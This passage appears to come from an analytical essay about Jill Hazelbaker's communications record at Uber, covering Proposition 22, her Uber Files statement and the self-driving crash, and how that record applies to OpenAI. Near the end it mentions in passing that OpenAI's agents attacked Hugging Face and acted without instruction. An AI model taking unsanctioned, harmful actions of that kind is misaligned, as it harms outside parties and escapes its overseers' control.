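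The companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, about ten times as much as their opponents, making the ballot measure the most expensive in California's history at the time. Uber also put campaign messages in its app. Some drivers sued, claiming the messages improperly pressured them, but a judge declined to stop the messages before the election. On 3 November 2020, about 59% of voters approved the measure. The following month, Uber added a fee to California fares to pay for the new benefits.

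A union and several drivers then challenged the measure in court. A judge struck it down in 2021, an appeal court restored most of it in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024. The Supreme Court ruled only that voters, and not just the legislature, could take these drivers out of the state's workers' compensation system. It did not rule on whether the measure was fair to drivers.

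Hazelbaker headed the three departments most likely to work on such a campaign. She already ran policy and communications, and Uber's *Form 8-K* (2019) records that she took over marketing that June. But her titles don't show which decisions she made. Other executives were deeply involved, notably Tony West, the chief legal officer, and other companies paid for much of the advertising. It would be wrong to credit her personally with the victory or to blame her for what drivers lost by it.

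The result is also poor evidence of how well the campaign persuaded people. Many Californians may have voted for cheap rides they already liked, and nobody can say how a more evenly funded contest would have ended.

### The Uber Files and her reply

On 10 July 2022 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its media partners began publishing the Uber Files, an investigation based on leaked emails, texts and presentations from nearly 30 countries. They reported that Uber had used stealth technology to thwart regulators and police in at least six countries and lobbied world leaders to change laws and help it avoid taxes. ICIJ's *Statement from Uber spokesperson on The Uber Files* identifies Hazelbaker as the person who responded on the company's behalf.

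Her role is better documented here than in the earlier episodes because the reply was issued under her name. In *Statement on the ICIJ Investigation*, Hazelbaker (2022) first noted that reporters had already published thousands of stories about Uber's mistakes before 2017. She called the events of that year one of the most infamous reckonings in American corporate history. She then listed changes under Khosrowshahi, including changes to the leadership team and company values, an independent board chair and stricter compliance. She wrote that Uber would not "make excuses" for its past and asked the public to judge it by the previous five years and those to come.

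It was a shrewd reply. By conceding the past as a whole, she avoided a long argument about which allegations were true. She also made the story sound old, which it partly was. But her statement didn't address any particular allegation, so readers couldn't learn from it whether Uber had hidden data from the police in a given city.

Hazelbaker's best-known figure is also weaker than it looks. She wrote that 90% of Uber's employees had joined since Khosrowshahi took over, as evidence that it was literally a different company. But any company that grows quickly and loses staff at an ordinary rate will have mostly new employees within five years, whether or not it reforms. Hazelbaker herself joined before Khosrowshahi, and her first two years at Uber overlap with the leaked documents, which run from 2013 to 2017 according to ICIJ's *Statement from Travis Kalanick’s spokesperson on the Uber Files*.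 The overlap doesn't show that she took part in any of the conduct they describe, but it does make her an odd person to argue that Uber had broken with its past.

Uber stuck to this answer. Khosrowshahi told a French parliamentary committee in 2023 that he was "not here to defend Uber's past mistakes", as ICIJ reported, and an Uber lobbyist told a European Parliament hearing much the same. Khosrowshahi had also written something close to it about the data breach in 2017. OpenAI was nowhere near this consistent in 2026, and consistency is probably the most useful habit Hazelbaker could bring. But it depends on the chief executive, and Altman has a history of giving his own answers rather than repeating the agreed one as Khosrowshahi did.

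Khosrowshahi also told the committee that a European plan to improve conditions for platform workers was out of touch and excessive. So Uber had stopped defending its old lobbying methods but was still resisting stricter labour rules. Critics could fairly complain that the company had changed its conduct more than its aims. Hazelbaker said in her statement that Uber now worked with unions and taxi companies it had once fought, which partly answers this complaint.

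Criticism of Uber's safety record continued under the new management. A January letter from the Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained that Uber's background checks in many states let through people convicted of assault, stalking or child abuse, as long as the convictions were at least seven years old. The letter drew on reporting by the New York Times. In its defense, Uber says on its website that it tracks even complaints it doesn't publish, bans people after repeated reports and uses data to avoid risky matches between drivers and riders. This doesn't directly address the letter's complaint, which is about whom Uber approves in the first place. Hazelbaker was responsible for explaining Uber's policy at the time, but she didn't oversee its safety operations until May.

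### Why OpenAI can't simply repeat Uber's recovery

Le Monde Informatique credits Hazelbaker with helping to turn Uber from a start-up in constant crisis into one of the world's main technology platforms. That is reasonable if "helping" means only that she contributed. Between the spring and the end of 2017, Uber replaced its chief executive, dismissed staff, changed its rules for drivers and told the public about the breach. Hazelbaker ran communications both before and after Kalanick left, so her presence can't explain the difference between the two periods. The new chief executive is a much more likely cause.

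Hazelbaker's reply to the Uber Files worked because the person responsible had left the company. She couldn't write the same statement for OpenAI, because Altman and Brockman have led it from the beginning and were in charge when the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI replaced many senior executives in 2026, but those changes gave Brockman more power. If Hazelbaker asks people to judge the company by its future conduct, they will reasonably ask what has changed in its leadership.

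Uber's scandals were also mostly about what people had done. A company can fire a manager who harasses an engineer, or forbid its staff to pay hackers to keep quiet. But OpenAI's agents did things nobody had told them to do, and firing someone doesn't make the next model safer.

A closer parallel from her years at Uber came in March 2018, when one of the company's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its road tests for nine months, published a safety report and returned with slower cars and two trained employees in each. Federal investigators later blamed the inattentive safety driver most directly, but also faulted Uber's weak procedures for assessing risk. As with OpenAI's pauses in training, the important decisions were about testing, and a communications chief could influence them only by persuading the people who ran the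 tests. But Uber could sell its self-driving business, as it did in 2020, because it had another one, while OpenAI could hardly give up training AI models.

After the breach, Uber promised regulators that it would report certain incidents and could be fined if it didn't, whereas OpenAI's procedure for publishing misalignment incidents is voluntary. If Hazelbaker had to argue for disclosure at Uber after 2018, she could point to that legal obligation, but at OpenAI she will more often have to rely on her own authority.

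She will also have fewer departments to call on at OpenAI, where a campaign like the one for Proposition 22 would need the cooperation of Lehane and whoever runs marketing. Her experience of such campaigns will still be useful to them, but it doesn't guarantee that the three departments will agree.

Uber's share sale offers OpenAI little reassurance either. The company priced its shares at $45 in May 2019, and they closed nearly 8% lower on the first day. A month later Khosrowshahi removed his chief operating officer and marketing chief, which shocked investors, according to Dan Ives, an analyst quoted by Fortune. Uber's losses and market conditions probably affected the share price far more than anything Hazelbaker's press office did, and the same is likely true of OpenAI.
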